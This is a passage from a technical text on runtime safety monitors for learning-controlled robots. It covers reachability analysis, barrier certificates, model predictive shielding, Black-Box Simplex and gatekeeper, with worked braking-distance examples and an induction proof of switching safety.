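Harder problems need a numerical solution. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, start from the end of a time horizon $H$, where $V(x,H)=l(x)$, and work backwards with the equation

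$$\min\left\{\,l(x)-V,\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_{u}\min_{w}\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}f(x,u,w)\right\}=0.$$

Here $f$ gives the robot's motion under command $u$ and disturbance $w$. The first term keeps $V$ from exceeding $l$, so a collision still counts even if the robot later moves clear. The second term tracks how $V$ changes when $u$ is chosen to raise it as much as possible and $w$ to lower it as much as possible. As the horizon grows, $V$ settles to a fixed function inside the safe region.

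The calculation takes the equations of motion, the limits on the commands, a bound on the disturbance at each state and the safety requirement. It produces a table of values on a grid and a backup controller, which in each state picks the command that raises $V$ fastest against the worst disturbance. The resulting region is the largest that any backup could achieve under the same assumptions. Engineers who already have a backup can replace the maximum over $u$ in the equation with that backup's commands, which gives its smaller region.

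Fisac and colleagues tested the method on a quadrotor that had to stay between the floor and a height of 2.8 m. The model had only two state variables, height and vertical speed, with a disturbance of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. They started the learning controller with all its weights at zero, so it first let the quadrotor fall. The safety controller took over at the computed boundary, commanded full thrust and brought the quadrotor to a hover just above the floor. After about a minute of practice, the learning controller roughly followed its reference path, and the quadrotor had not crashed.

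Their basic rule lets the learned policy act whenever $V(x)>0$. This is correct if the monitor watches continuously, but with a control period of 0.1 seconds it allows the 0.77 m/s collision worked out earlier. Mitchell, Chen and Oishi (2012) point out in *Ensuring Safety of Nonlinear Sampled Data Systems through Reachability* that earlier algorithms for nonlinear systems assumed continuous feedback and instant changes of command. They developed an algorithm for a controller that receives measurements periodically and holds each command until the next measurement. Mitchell and Kaynama later refined the approach in *An Improved Algorithm for Robust Safety Analysis of Sampled Data Systems*.

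A cruder remedy is to switch at a positive threshold of $V$ large enough to cover the greatest possible drop in one period. For a robot with a top speed of 2 m/s, that drop is 0.3075 m. At 1 m/s, the same threshold requires a gap of 0.5575 m, which is 15 cm more than necessary.

The grid also introduces error. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) note in *Computing Sound and Accurate Upper and Lower Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that classical solvers do not account for discretisation error and can make the set of unsafe states too small. Their method computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on $V$ and refines the grid by splitting cells. Even if the table is correct, the monitor can introduce error by rounding. If the table lists speeds in steps of 0.2 m/s and the monitor rounds 2.09 m/s down to 2.0, it underestimates the stopping distance by 9 cm.

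### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves that a region is recoverable without computing every path through it. It is a function $h(x)$ that is negative in every unsafe state. Under the backup, it must also satisfy

$$\dot h(x)+\sigma(h(x))\ge 0,$$

where $\sigma$ is an increasing function with $\sigma(0)=0$. This lets $h$ fall while it is large but stops the fall as it approaches zero, so a robot that starts with $h>0$ never reaches an unsafe state. The ellipsoid from the classic Simplex method is a special case, with $h$ equal to one minus the Lyapunov function. For the braking robot, $h=d-v^2/4$ works, because it stays constant while the backup brakes.

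The certificate describes behavior under the backup, so the monitor must also account for one period under the policy. Damare and colleagues predict $h$ at the end of the period with a Taylor expansion, which estimates a function's future value from its current value and rates of change. They subtract a bound $\lambda$ on the estimate's error, and the monitor switches to the backup if the result is zero or less.

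For the robot at 1 m/s with a proposed acceleration of 1 m/s², $h$ falls at 1.5 m/s. Over 0.1 seconds, a first-order expansion predicts a drop of 0.15 m, with an error of at most 0.0075 m. The policy may act if $d-0.25-0.15-0.0075>0$, so $d$ must again exceed 0.4075 m. If the policy instead proposes braking at 1 m/s², the test requires $d$ to exceed 0.3025 m, although the exact threshold is 0.2975 m. The test is 5 mm too strict because the monitor always subtracts the error bound, even when the true drop is smaller than predicted.

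The error bound holds only inside a box of permitted states, so the monitor also switches if the robot could leave the box during the period. This condition can cause unnecessary switches. At a top speed of 3 m/s, the robot's distance to a wall can shrink by 0.3 m in one period. If the box ended at the wall, the monitor would therefore switch whenever the robot came within 0.3 m of it, even if the robot was moving slowly. In theory, the designer can extend the box 0.3 m beyond the wall, since $h$ already accounts for collisions.

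Most of the computation happens in advance. It takes a model of the system, the backup controller and the safety requirement, and produces a certificate, which is a polynomial that the monitor evaluates once per period. Damare and colleagues found the certificate with sum-of-squares optimisation, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. The method needs polynomial equations of motion, although some other systems can be rewritten in that form. They also implemented an alternative that trains a small neural network as a candidate certificate and then checks it exactly with an optimisation solver. If the check fails, the solver's counterexample guides further training.

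Their test system was a small electricity grid in which a neural network controlled the voltage from solar panels. The voltage had to stay within 3% of its target, and the control period was 3.2 milliseconds. To test how early the monitor would switch, they replaced the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched after an average of 127.4 periods, and the voltage would have crossed the limit after an average of 130.2. This gap of less than three periods suggests that the monitor switched only slightly earlier than necessary, since even a perfect monitor must leave the backup some time to act. But the test covered only one fault in a slowly changing quantity, so it is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on a robot that swerves among obstacles.

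Safety filters face the same problem between decisions. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) also bounds the barrier with Taylor terms. It warns that several tightened constraints enforced at once may conflict and leave the filter no acceptable command. A switching monitor avoids this because it can hand over to the backup as soon as any test fails.

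### How the cost grows with the number of state variables

A grid with 31 points along each axis has 961 points for two state variables, and each additional variable multiplies that number by 31. The number of coefficients in a polynomial certificate grows far more slowly. The table compares the grid with a polynomial of degree four.

| State variables | Grid points | Polynomial coefficients |
|---|---|---|
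| 2 | 961 | 15 |
| 3 | 29,791 | 35 |
| 4 | 923,521 | 70 |
| 6 | 888 million | 210 |
| 10 | 820 trillion | 1,001 |

*Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) reports that offline solutions have typically taken minutes to hours. The paper's solver, running on a single workstation graphics card, takes 9 milliseconds for a standard pursuit problem with three variables and 16 milliseconds for one with four. Faster hardware doesn't change how quickly the computation grows as variables are added. At the same speed per grid point, a problem with ten variables would take more than five months, and its table of values would fill 3.3 petabytes.

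The polynomial's advantage is smaller than the coefficient counts suggest. The solver has to find those coefficients, and at a fixed degree even the best certificate may cover only a small part of the recoverable set, or there may be no certificate at all. A higher degree might help, but it brings back much of the computation. The certificates for the electricity grid had 41 terms with one power source, 67 with two and 92 with three.

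Neural networks can approximate a value function without a grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate results on benchmark problems with up to 80 variables. But an approximate value function can classify unrecoverable states as safe. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) tested for this error on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, starting flights from states that the networks had classified as safe. Its own method led to collisions in 0.004% to 0.16% of flights, depending on the surroundings, compared with 0.10% to 13.2% for DeepReach, an earlier neural method. Even a collision rate of 0.16%, or one flight in 625, is too high for a certified boundary.

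Engineers can also leave variables out of the model. Fisac and colleagues modeled their quadrotor with only two variables by letting a separate controller handle sideways motion and balance. In a later experiment, they turned on a fan that blew mainly from the side. That controller had to work harder to keep the quadrotor balanced, which disturbed the vertical motion in a way the model did not include. The quadrotor hit the ground several times when only the boundary protected it. It stayed off the ground when the researchers added a check that compared the model's predictions with measurements during flight.

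Obstacles also make the boundary harder to compute in advance. For a robot facing a single wall, the distance to the wall is a state variable, so one table works for every wall. In a cluttered room, the obstacle positions enter through $l(x)$. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that a robot discovering its surroundings would strictly need a new solution after every sensor update. A boundary computed offline therefore suits a fixed workspace, or hazards that a few relative distances can describe.

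### How worst-case assumptions cause early switching

A boundary that holds for every policy must be computed for the worst one. Suppose a policy drives a robot toward a shelf at 2 m/s, then brakes smoothly at 1 m/s² and would stop 2 cm away. When the robot has slowed to 0.4 m/s, it is 10 cm from the shelf. The worst-case formula requires 10.75 cm at that speed, in case the policy suddenly accelerates, so the monitor switches to the backup, which stops the robot 6 cm from the shelf. If the robot has to be within 3 cm to pick up an item, it can never do so, however good the policy is.

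Testing the proposed command solves this problem. A monitor that tests the policy's command to brake at 1 m/s² requires a gap of less than 6 cm at that point and never intervenes during the approach. Restricting the policy's acceleration near shelves would also help, provided a trusted component enforces the limit. A shorter control period would help too. At 2 m/s, the worst-case gap falls from 1.31 m to 1.03 m if the monitor runs every 0.01 seconds instead of every 0.1.

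Caution about the robot's surroundings has a similar effect. If the designers assume that the brakes may manage only 1.5 m/s², the gap needed at 1 m/s rises from 0.41 m to 0.51 m. Fisac and colleagues tried to reduce this kind of excess margin by estimating the disturbance from flight data. Their initial bound was deliberately wide and gave a small safe region. After ten seconds of data, the new region was too large because the estimate rested on too few measurements. The region computed after twenty seconds was between the first two in size. A bound estimated from data can be better than a guess, but with too little data it can be worse than a cautious one.

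Miller and colleagues consider existing switching rules too conservative, even those based on the exact recoverable set, and propose learning the rule instead. They use reinforcement learning to choose a controller at each step, with a reward for using the unverified one. They also adjust the rewards so that the best switching rule is guaranteed to be safe if its total reward is not negative. In most of their simulated aircraft scenarios, the learned rule used the unverified controller for significantly longer than existing methods did.

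The proof applies to a deterministic, finite-state model that includes the unverified controller's behaviour. The rule therefore goes out of date whenever engineers retrain the policy, as the quadruped's learned value does.

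## Checking the backup at run time

A monitor needs no stored boundary if it can simulate the backup quickly enough. In every control period, it predicts where the policy's proposed action would take the robot, then simulates the backup from there. It accepts the action only if the simulated robot reaches a state that engineers already know is safe, such as being stopped clear of the wall. The monitor can therefore check whether the next state is in the recoverable set without computing the whole set.

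### One check, step by step

The robot must start with a backup plan that works. If it is standing still, the plan can be to stay where it is. In each period, the monitor then takes these steps:

1. Measure the state $x$ and receive the policy's proposed command $u$.
2. Predict the robot's motion under $u$ for one period, ending in a state $x'$.
3. Simulate the backup from $x'$ for a time $T_B$.
4. Check that the whole predicted motion stays in the safe set $S$ and ends in the terminal set $S_0$, where the backup can keep the robot forever.
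5. If it does, send $u$ to the motors and save the simulated backup motion as the new plan.
6. If it doesn't, or if the calculation runs out of time, discard $u$ and follow the plan saved earlier.

The saved plan starts from the state the robot should reach after the last accepted command, so the robot can follow it if the next check fails. If several checks fail in a row, the robot continues along the same plan.

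Suppose the robot is 0.40 m from the wall, moving at 1 m/s, and the policy proposes holding that speed. After one period the robot would be 0.30 m from the wall. The backup needs 0.25 m to stop, so in simulation it stops the robot 5 cm from the wall. The monitor accepts the command and saves the braking plan. One period later the policy proposes the same speed, but the simulation now starts 0.20 m from the wall, too close for the backup to stop in time. The check fails, so the robot follows the saved plan and stops 5 cm from the wall.

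At a constant 1 m/s, the required gap is therefore 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 m. With the stored boundary, the system would have switched to the backup at 0.40 m, because that boundary required a gap of 0.4075 m in case the policy accelerated.

The smaller gap is safe only if the monitor has access to the command and the robot executes it exactly. Suppose the monitor accepts a constant speed at exactly 0.35 m, but the command reaches the motors one period late, while they are still executing an earlier command to accelerate at 1 m/s². The robot ends the period 0.245 m from the wall at 1.1 m/s, and even with full braking it hits the wall at 0.48 m/s. Designers can add a margin for small errors. If the actual acceleration may differ from the command by up to 0.2 m/s², the required gap grows to 0.361 m. A policy that outputs target speeds instead of accelerations makes the prediction harder, because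 the monitor also needs a model of how the motor controller tracks those speeds.

### Real-time reachability

A simulation follows one path from one starting state, but with noisy sensors and uneven brakes, the robot could be on any of many nearby paths. A reachability calculation covers all of them. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) moved this calculation into the control loop. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes this kind of test, in which the monitor computes what would happen if the complex controller acted for one control interval and the safety controller acted from then on.

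The method still uses some offline work. According to *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019), it combines the linear matrix inequalities of the classic ellipsoid method with online reachability. The ellipsoid becomes the terminal set, so the robot can start outside it but must end up inside.

In the parking example, the ellipse allowed speeds up to 1.4 m/s at the parking point, 1 m from the wall. If the robot passes that point at 1.6 m/s under the same linear backup, it enters the ellipse after just over half a second, stays at least 0.31 m from the wall, and needs no more than 1.96 m/s² of braking. An online check can accept this state, which a monitor that tests only the ellipse has to reject.

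The calculation has to finish before the next command is due. Earlier online algorithms gave a rough answer first and refined it for as long as time allowed, but many safety-critical systems need a guaranteed limit on the running time of every task. Lübke and Schupp (2021), in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, showed that one precision setting can bound the number of iterations. The smallest guaranteed limit on their microcontroller was 32.861 milliseconds, which fits within the robot's control period of 100 milliseconds but is too long for a drone whose controller runs every 4 milliseconds. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* warns that reachability would be too slow at run time for systems with many state variables.

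*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applied the approach to a one-tenth-scale racing car with a learned controller. The monitor computes where the car could go over a short horizon, and a safety controller takes over if that region touches an obstacle or the region an opponent's car could reach. The monitor doesn't check whether the safety controller could still prevent the collision, so it may switch too late, like the monitor that looked only 0.4 seconds ahead.

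### Model predictive shielding

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, used simulation instead of reachability. The method assumes that the robot's dynamics are known and deterministic and that its sensors locate obstacles accurately, so a single simulated path is enough. The computation needed for a check grows in proportion to the number of simulated steps, and a check that runs out of time counts as a failure.

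Bastani's backup combines a recovery policy, which brings the robot to rest, with an equilibrium policy, which keeps it there. For a running robot, the recovery policy would bring it to a standing stop and the equilibrium policy would keep it upright. The recovery policy can be an unverified neural network because the monitor simulates it from the state in question before relying on it. If the simulation is accurate, this removes the main objection to learned backups. The equilibrium policy does need a proof. Bastani uses a linear controller and finds a region around the resting state that the robot provably never leaves under that controller.

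The experiment used a simulated cart that had to move to the right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians, or about 9°, of upright. Bastani trained the task policy and the recovery policy on runs of 200 steps, and each check simulated up to 100 steps of recovery. In 200-step test runs, the unshielded policy was always safe, and the shield only reduced the distance the cart travelled. In 1,000-step runs, the unshielded policy still moved the cart well but almost never kept the pole within the limit, while the shielded policy remained safe in every state.

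Bastani also tested a shield that had no recovery policy and accepted a command only if it led straight into the terminal set. This shield was also safe, but the cart hardly moved.

The perfect safety record is an experimental result, because the proof does not strictly cover this cart. The method for certifying the resting region requires polynomial equations. The cart's equations are not polynomials, so Bastani used a close approximation.

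When a check fails, Bastani's monitor does not replay a saved plan but runs the backup from the current state. If the model is exact, the two are equivalent, since the last successful check simulated the backup from that very state. If the robot drifts from the prediction, the earlier simulation no longer applies exactly. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) therefore keeps the current backup controller, checks at each step whether it would still work, and builds a new one if it would not. (*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is a later extension of the basic rule.)

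If the monitor has to learn the dynamics from data, the guarantee becomes probabilistic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* simulates a region of possible states around the backup's path and illustrates the check with 99.99% confidence regions. If the monitor runs ten checks a second, a prediction that fails once in 10,000 checks would fail about every 17 minutes. Most of these failures would do no harm, because the robot is usually well away from the boundary.

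### Black-Box Simplex

Bastani's method still needs a verified controller for the resting state. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), neither the policy nor the backup has to be verified. The policy passes its proposed command to the backup, which returns a sequence of commands starting with that one. The monitor checks the sequence in simulation and stores it if it passes. If the sequence fails, or if a controller crashes or takes too long, the monitor sends the next command from the last stored sequence.

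When the stored commands run out, the monitor repeats the last one forever. A sequence must therefore be "permanently safe", meaning the system stays safe both while the sequence runs and while its last command repeats. The guarantee requires an accurate model, a monitor that accepts only permanently safe sequences, and one such sequence at the start. The paper also proves that the policy keeps control throughout if all its commands are recoverable, the backup finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence. Practical backups may miss safe sequences, which causes unnecessary interventions but not collisions.

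Replaying stored commands is riskier than running a backup that reacts to measurements. Suppose the robot's stored sequence is to brake from 2 m/s at 2 m/s² for one second and then apply zero acceleration. If the brakes deliver only 1.9 m/s², the robot is still moving at 0.1 m/s when the braking ends, and it rolls on until it hits the wall. A backup that measures the speed would keep braking. A better last command for the stored sequence would be "hold the brakes on".

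Mehmood and colleagues first tested the architecture on simulated robots that started on a circle with a radius of 10 units and had to cross to the opposite side. In a run with 12 robots, the monitor rejected the proposed sequence ten times and used the stored one instead. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, where the required minimum was 1.7.

The terminal condition in this test was too weak. It counted a sequence as permanently safe if the paths the robots were on at the end did not cross. But two robots approaching each other on parallel paths 1 unit apart meet this condition, and they pass each other at well under the minimum distance. For robots moving at constant velocity, a sound condition is that no two are getting closer.

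The second study used a condition more like this one. It simulated groups of F-16s crossing a circle, with a backup made of neural networks that compress a large table of collision avoidance advice. The networks were designed for encounters between two aircraft, and with three, they let two aircraft come within 175 feet of each other. When the monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet, the smallest separation was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. The monitor let them pass at 1,600 feet, so their detours were smaller.

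The largest test had 15 aircraft and 240 state variables, far too many for a grid. The closest pair came within 1,500.5 feet, half a foot above the minimum. The commands were checked with an exact copy of the model that simulated the aircraft, so this margin is weak evidence that the aircraft would stay far enough apart in gusty air. Speed would also be a problem. The software simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so in the two seconds between decisions it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for all 15 in turn, while an aircraft took almost a minute to reach the centre of the circle.

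### gatekeeper

The methods above check whether the backup would work after one more period of the policy, so they can interrupt a policy that is about to swerve safely around a post. Suppose the robot is 4.2 m from the post and moving at 4 m/s. A one-period check fails because braking takes 4 m, and the robot would be closer than that after another period. Yet if the policy starts to swerve 3 m from the post as planned, the robot will be clear of it after about 0.85 seconds, and braking will then be safe.

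In *gatekeeper*, Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022) therefore let the monitor choose when the backup takes over. The monitor simulates the planned motion for a time $T_S$, followed by the backup for $T_B$. It searches for the largest $T_S$, up to a limit $T_H$, for which the whole motion stays in $S$ and ends in $S_0$. In the example, a switch after 0.9 seconds passes the check. The monitor then saves the complete path, including the swerve, as the "committed trajectory". If no switching time passes the check in a later period, the robot continues along the last committed trajectory.

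Once the robot is less than 4 m from the post, braking alone can no longer prevent a collision, so safety now depends on the swerve. Agrawal and colleagues have a trusted tracking controller follow the committed trajectory, even if the planner later produces a different one. In Kim and colleagues' version, the policy stays in control until the approved time runs out, which is safe only if the policy acts as the simulation predicted.

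A one-period check matters for learned policies because it needs only the command the policy has just proposed. A path planner outputs where the robot should go over the next few seconds, so the monitor can simulate and save that path. But a network that turns each camera image into a single command outputs no path, and to predict its later commands the monitor would have to predict the images as well.

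The proof for gatekeeper assumes that a backup and a terminal set exist, and that the tracking controller stays within a known distance of its path. It also assumes that any space the sensors report as safe is safe, and that later measurements never show it to be unsafe. For moving obstacles, this requires a limit on their speed.

The first experiment simulated a helicopter following the edge of a wildfire for 50 minutes. The fire could spread at up to 8 km/h, and the helicopter received a new thermal image only every ten seconds. It was supposed to fly 100 m from the fire at 15 m/s. Without a safety check, it went as far as 32 m into the fire. A filter that blended the planned and backup commands kept it safe, but at an average distance of 240 m and a speed of 10 m/s. With gatekeeper, the averages were 108 m and 14.9 m/s, and the helicopter never entered the fire. When the researchers doubled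 the assumed maximum spread rate, the average distance rose to 148 m and the speed fell to 12.1 m/s.

Agrawal and colleagues also simulated a quadrotor in 15 obstacle courses and compared gatekeeper with a filter that solves an optimisation problem in every period. There were no collisions with either. The quadrotor reached its goal in 13 courses with gatekeeper and in 10 with the other filter, and gatekeeper's checks took about a tenth of the time. However, the quadrotor flew more slowly with gatekeeper in the five easiest courses. In one of them it averaged 0.35 m/s, compared with 0.90 m/s with the other filter.

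In a physical test, an 820-gram quadrotor did all its mapping, planning and checking on board, running gatekeeper 20 times a second. The backup controller stopped the quadrotor and turned it to view its surroundings. The planner first proposed a path through a gap 0.45 m wide. The quadrotor was 0.3 m across, but the check required 0.58 m to allow for the map's resolution and tracking error. Gatekeeper rejected the path, and the quadrotor stopped. To get it moving again, the software placed a virtual obstacle on the rejected path, which forced the planner to find another route. This happened nine times before the quadrotor reached its goal.

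If the monitor requires the same margin along the whole path, a small disturbance can leave the robot stopped so close to an obstacle that no new path passes the check, and the backup then holds it there forever. Agrawal and colleagues avoid this by requiring a larger margin at the end of the path. In the quadrotor tests, it was 0.2 m at the end and 0.1 m along the rest of the path.

*Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025) includes gatekeeper among methods demonstrated on real quadrotors. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) derives limits on how far gatekeeper's trajectories can fall short of optimal. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) adapts the method to aircraft flying in formation.

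### How much the later switch helps

Kim and colleagues prove that model predictive shielding is a special case of gatekeeper in which the monitor tries only one switching time, the next control period. Given the same backup, gatekeeper therefore accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, and possibly more.

In one of their simulations, a robot had to travel along a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway swept through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The backup drove the robot into a recess in the wall. With model predictive shielding, the robot kept returning to the recess and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, it waited for the obstacle to pass once and then completed the trip. The nominal policy controlled the robot 55.3% of the time with model predictive shielding and 87.5% with gatekeeper. In a highway simulation, gatekeeper never intervened, while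 model predictive shielding left the nominal policy in control only 67.5% of the time because it made unnecessary lane changes.

The hallway result depends on predicting the obstacle's motion correctly. Gatekeeper approved six seconds of the policy's motion at a time, on average. If the obstacle moved 10% faster than expected, it would be 1.8 m ahead of its predicted position after six seconds. A monitor that checks motion further ahead must either predict its surroundings more accurately or allow for more possibilities, and allowing for more possibilities would reduce the advantage.

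### Comparison with a stored boundary

Unlike a stored boundary, a run-time check has to simulate the motion in every period. The table gives some reported times, though the tests used different computers and models.

| Test | Policy and backup simulated | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, shielding in the hallway | 0.1 s + 12 s | 1.3 ms on average |
| Kim and colleagues, gatekeeper in the hallway | up to 10 s + 12 s | 10.9 ms on average, or 1.3 ms in parallel |
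| Mehmood and colleagues, seven robots with uncertainty | 3.6 s in total | 1.5 to 2 ms |
| Agrawal and colleagues, simulated quadrotor | up to 2 s + 2 s | about 3.3 ms typically, 12.5 ms at most |
| Agrawal and colleagues, simulated helicopter | up to 120 s + 120 s | 3.4 ms typically |

This computation grows far more slowly with the number of state variables than a grid does, because each new variable adds only one equation to the simulation. The seven robots had 28 state variables in total, and their check still accounted for uncertainty in the measurements or the motion. It was fast partly because the robots' equations were linear, and reachability is much harder to compute for nonlinear systems.

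Learned boundaries can also avoid the grid, but they may be difficult to train. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) computed one for a small racing car with seven state variables. Training for the car took more computing time and data than training for a quadrotor with 13 state variables. On the same car, DeepReach only reproduced the safety requirement, as though the car could stop instantly.

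The simulated horizon must be long enough for the backup maneuver to finish. If the robot's monitor simulates only 0.8 seconds of braking, a robot that starts at 2 m/s is still moving at 0.4 m/s when the simulation ends. The check then fails even in an empty room, so the monitor intervenes unnecessarily and the robot can never exceed 1.6 m/s. Similarly, if gatekeeper's search limit $T_H$ is too short, or the monitor tries too few switching times, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding.

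If the model is accurate and the horizon is long enough, a one-period check switches to the backup only when the backup could not recover from the next state. It therefore avoids the extra margins of a stored boundary. The next check can also account for a newly discovered obstacle. In a test with seven F-16s, Mehmood and colleagues reduced the required separation from 1,500 feet to 1,000 and then 500 without retraining any networks.

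In unfamiliar surroundings, sensor range limits the robot's speed. If the wheeled robot can detect obstacles up to 8 m ahead and treats everything beyond that as occupied, it has to be able to stop within 8 m. Its monitor therefore caps its sustained speed at about 5.5 m/s, even if the floor ahead is empty.

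## Proving that the switching rule is safe

A stored boundary and a run-time simulation both test whether the robot will still be recoverable at the end of the next control period. An eight-hour shift contains 288,000 control periods of 0.1 seconds. Engineers prove by induction that the robot stays recoverable through all of them, by showing that it starts in a recoverable state and that no single period can take it out of one.

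### The proof

Let $x_k$ be the robot's state at the monitor's $k$-th decision, counting from $k = 0$. The claim is that $x_k$ is in the recoverable set $R$ for every $k$, and that the robot stays in the safe set $S$ between decisions.

The robot starts in $R$, so the claim holds at decision 0. Now suppose that $x_k$ is in $R$. There are two cases:

- The monitor lets the policy act. It does this only if the robot is certain to stay in $S$ during the period and to end it in $R$, so $x_{k+1}$ is in $R$.
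- The backup acts. Because $x_k$ is in $R$, the backup would keep the robot in $S$ forever from there. The state one period later lies on that same safe path, so the backup can also keep the robot safe from $x_{k+1}$, which is therefore in $R$.

The same argument then applies to decision $k+1$ and to every later one.

The second case assumes that restarting the backup has the same effect as letting it continue. This is true if the backup's command depends only on the current state. Suppose the backup builds up brake pressure over 0.2 seconds and starts from zero each time it takes over. If the policy regains control for one period in the middle of a stop, the pressure has to build up again, and the robot needs more room to stop. The proof still works if the engineers include the brake pressure in the state.

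Engineers rarely know $R$ exactly, but the monitor can use any subset of it. If the set includes any state outside $R$, the proof fails. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes an intuitive way to construct the set, which is to take all the states from which the backup eventually reaches its target and remove those that violate a safety constraint. This is not enough, because the backup may pass through a removed state on its way to the target. For example, a backup that steers the robot to a parking point 1 m from a wall would get there from almost any state if the robot could pass through the wall. In one such state, the robot is 0.1 m from the wall and moving towards it at 1 m/s. This state stays in the set because the robot is not touching the wall, but the robot needs 0.25 m to stop, so it will hit the wall.

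### Breaking one assumption at a time

Suppose the robot is 0.41 m from the wall and moving at 1 m/s. The worst-case rule requires at least 0.4075 m, so the monitor lets the policy act, and the policy accelerates at 1 m/s². At the next decision, the robot is 0.305 m from the wall and moving at 1.1 m/s. The backup takes over and stops the robot 2.5 mm from the wall. Each row of the table describes this sequence with one thing changed.

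| Assumption | What happens instead | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| The robot starts in the recoverable set | An operator starts the system 0.20 m from the wall, and the backup brakes at once | 0.45 m/s |
| The monitor decides every 0.1 s | It misses the second decision | 0.82 m/s |
| The policy can accelerate at no more than 1 m/s² | The motors deliver 1.5 m/s² | 0.34 m/s |
| The backup brakes at 2 m/s² | The floor is wet and the brakes manage 1.5 m/s² | 0.54 m/s |
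| The distance reading is correct | The sensor reads 5 cm too much | 0.44 m/s |
| The speed reading is correct | The sensor reads 1 m/s when the robot is moving at 1.1 m/s | 0.51 m/s |
| The obstacle stands still | It is a trolley approaching at 0.2 m/s | 0.74 m/s |

In every row except the first, the policy accelerates towards the wall at the edge of the permitted region. A sensible policy would rarely do that, so a robot can run for months without a collision even if one of the assumptions is false. A collision-free record is therefore weak evidence that the assumptions hold.

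Some assumptions are harder to quantify. The list of hazards must be complete, the backup must run when the monitor selects it, and changes in the surroundings must not suddenly make a recoverable state unrecoverable. If a person steps out from behind a shelf 0.2 m ahead of the robot, the robot is outside $R$ before either controller has acted.

### Margins for delay and measurement error

Every real system has some delay and measurement error. The proof can allow for both if engineers can bound them, but the gap must then be larger.

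Suppose a switch takes effect one period late because the motors are still executing an earlier command. The robot may then spend two periods under the policy between the monitor's measurement and the start of braking. From 1 m/s, it could travel 0.22 m in that time and reach 1.2 m/s, and it would then need another 0.36 m to stop. This raises the required gap from 0.41 m to 0.58 m.

For measurement error, the monitor assumes that the robot is as close and as fast as the readings allow. Let $\hat d$ and $\hat v$ be the measured gap and speed, $e_d$ and $e_v$ the largest errors, and $\tau$ the longest time from a measurement to the start of braking if the monitor doesn't switch until its next decision. The policy may act only if

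$$\hat d\ \ge\ e_d+(\hat v+e_v)\tau+\frac{a\tau^2}{2}+\frac{(\hat v+e_v+a\tau)^2}{2b}.$$

With $\tau=0.2$ s and errors of up to 0.05 m and 0.05 m/s, the required gap at a measured speed of 1 m/s is 0.05 + 0.21 + 0.02 + 0.3906, or about 0.671 m.

| Measured speed | No extra delay or error | Switch one period late | Late switch and measurement errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.24 m | 0.32 m |
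| 1 m/s | 0.41 m | 0.58 m | 0.67 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.31 m | 1.63 m | 1.75 m |

If the brakes may also slow the robot at only 1.5 m/s², the gap at 1 m/s becomes 0.80 m, almost twice the original. The proof has to assume that all these problems occur together, even if that almost never happens.

The ground-robot proof by Mitsch and colleagues already accounts for the delay. Its time limit includes sensor and actuator delays, computation time, and the interval between decisions, so entering 0.2 seconds in their formula also gives 0.58 m.

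A monitor can use a smaller margin if it stores the command in progress. If that command holds the robot at 1 m/s for the coming period, only the period after that is uncertain. Without measurement error, the required gap is then 0.1 + 0.4075 = 0.5075 m instead of 0.58 m.

Limits on sensor error are harder to justify than limits on delay. Suppose the distance error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 cm. A 5 cm margin is then 2.5 standard deviations, and about 0.6% of readings overstate the gap by more than that. At ten readings a second, this happens roughly every 16 seconds if the errors are independent. Most of these readings do no harm because the robot is far from the boundary, but the proof no longer covers every period.

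### SOTER

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) built this kind of proof into a programming framework for robots. A SOTER program consists of nodes, small programs that run at fixed intervals and exchange messages. The programmer supplies a policy, a backup, a control period $\Delta$ and two nested regions of states, and the compiler generates the monitor. The robot must never leave the outer region, $\phi_{safe}$. The inner region, $\phi_{safer}$, determines when the policy may regain control.

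While the policy controls the robot, the monitor checks every period whether any sequence of commands could take the robot out of $\phi_{safe}$ within $2\Delta$. If so, it switches to the backup. The check covers two periods because the backup runs on its own schedule and may not issue its first command until almost $\Delta$ after the decision. For the wheeled robot, this 0.2-second lookahead again gives the 0.58 m gap.

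The safety theorem applies to "well-formed" modules, which meet four conditions:

1. The monitor runs once every $\Delta$, and both controllers run at least that often. They also send their commands to the same outputs.
2. From any state in $\phi_{safe}$, the backup keeps the robot in $\phi_{safe}$ forever.
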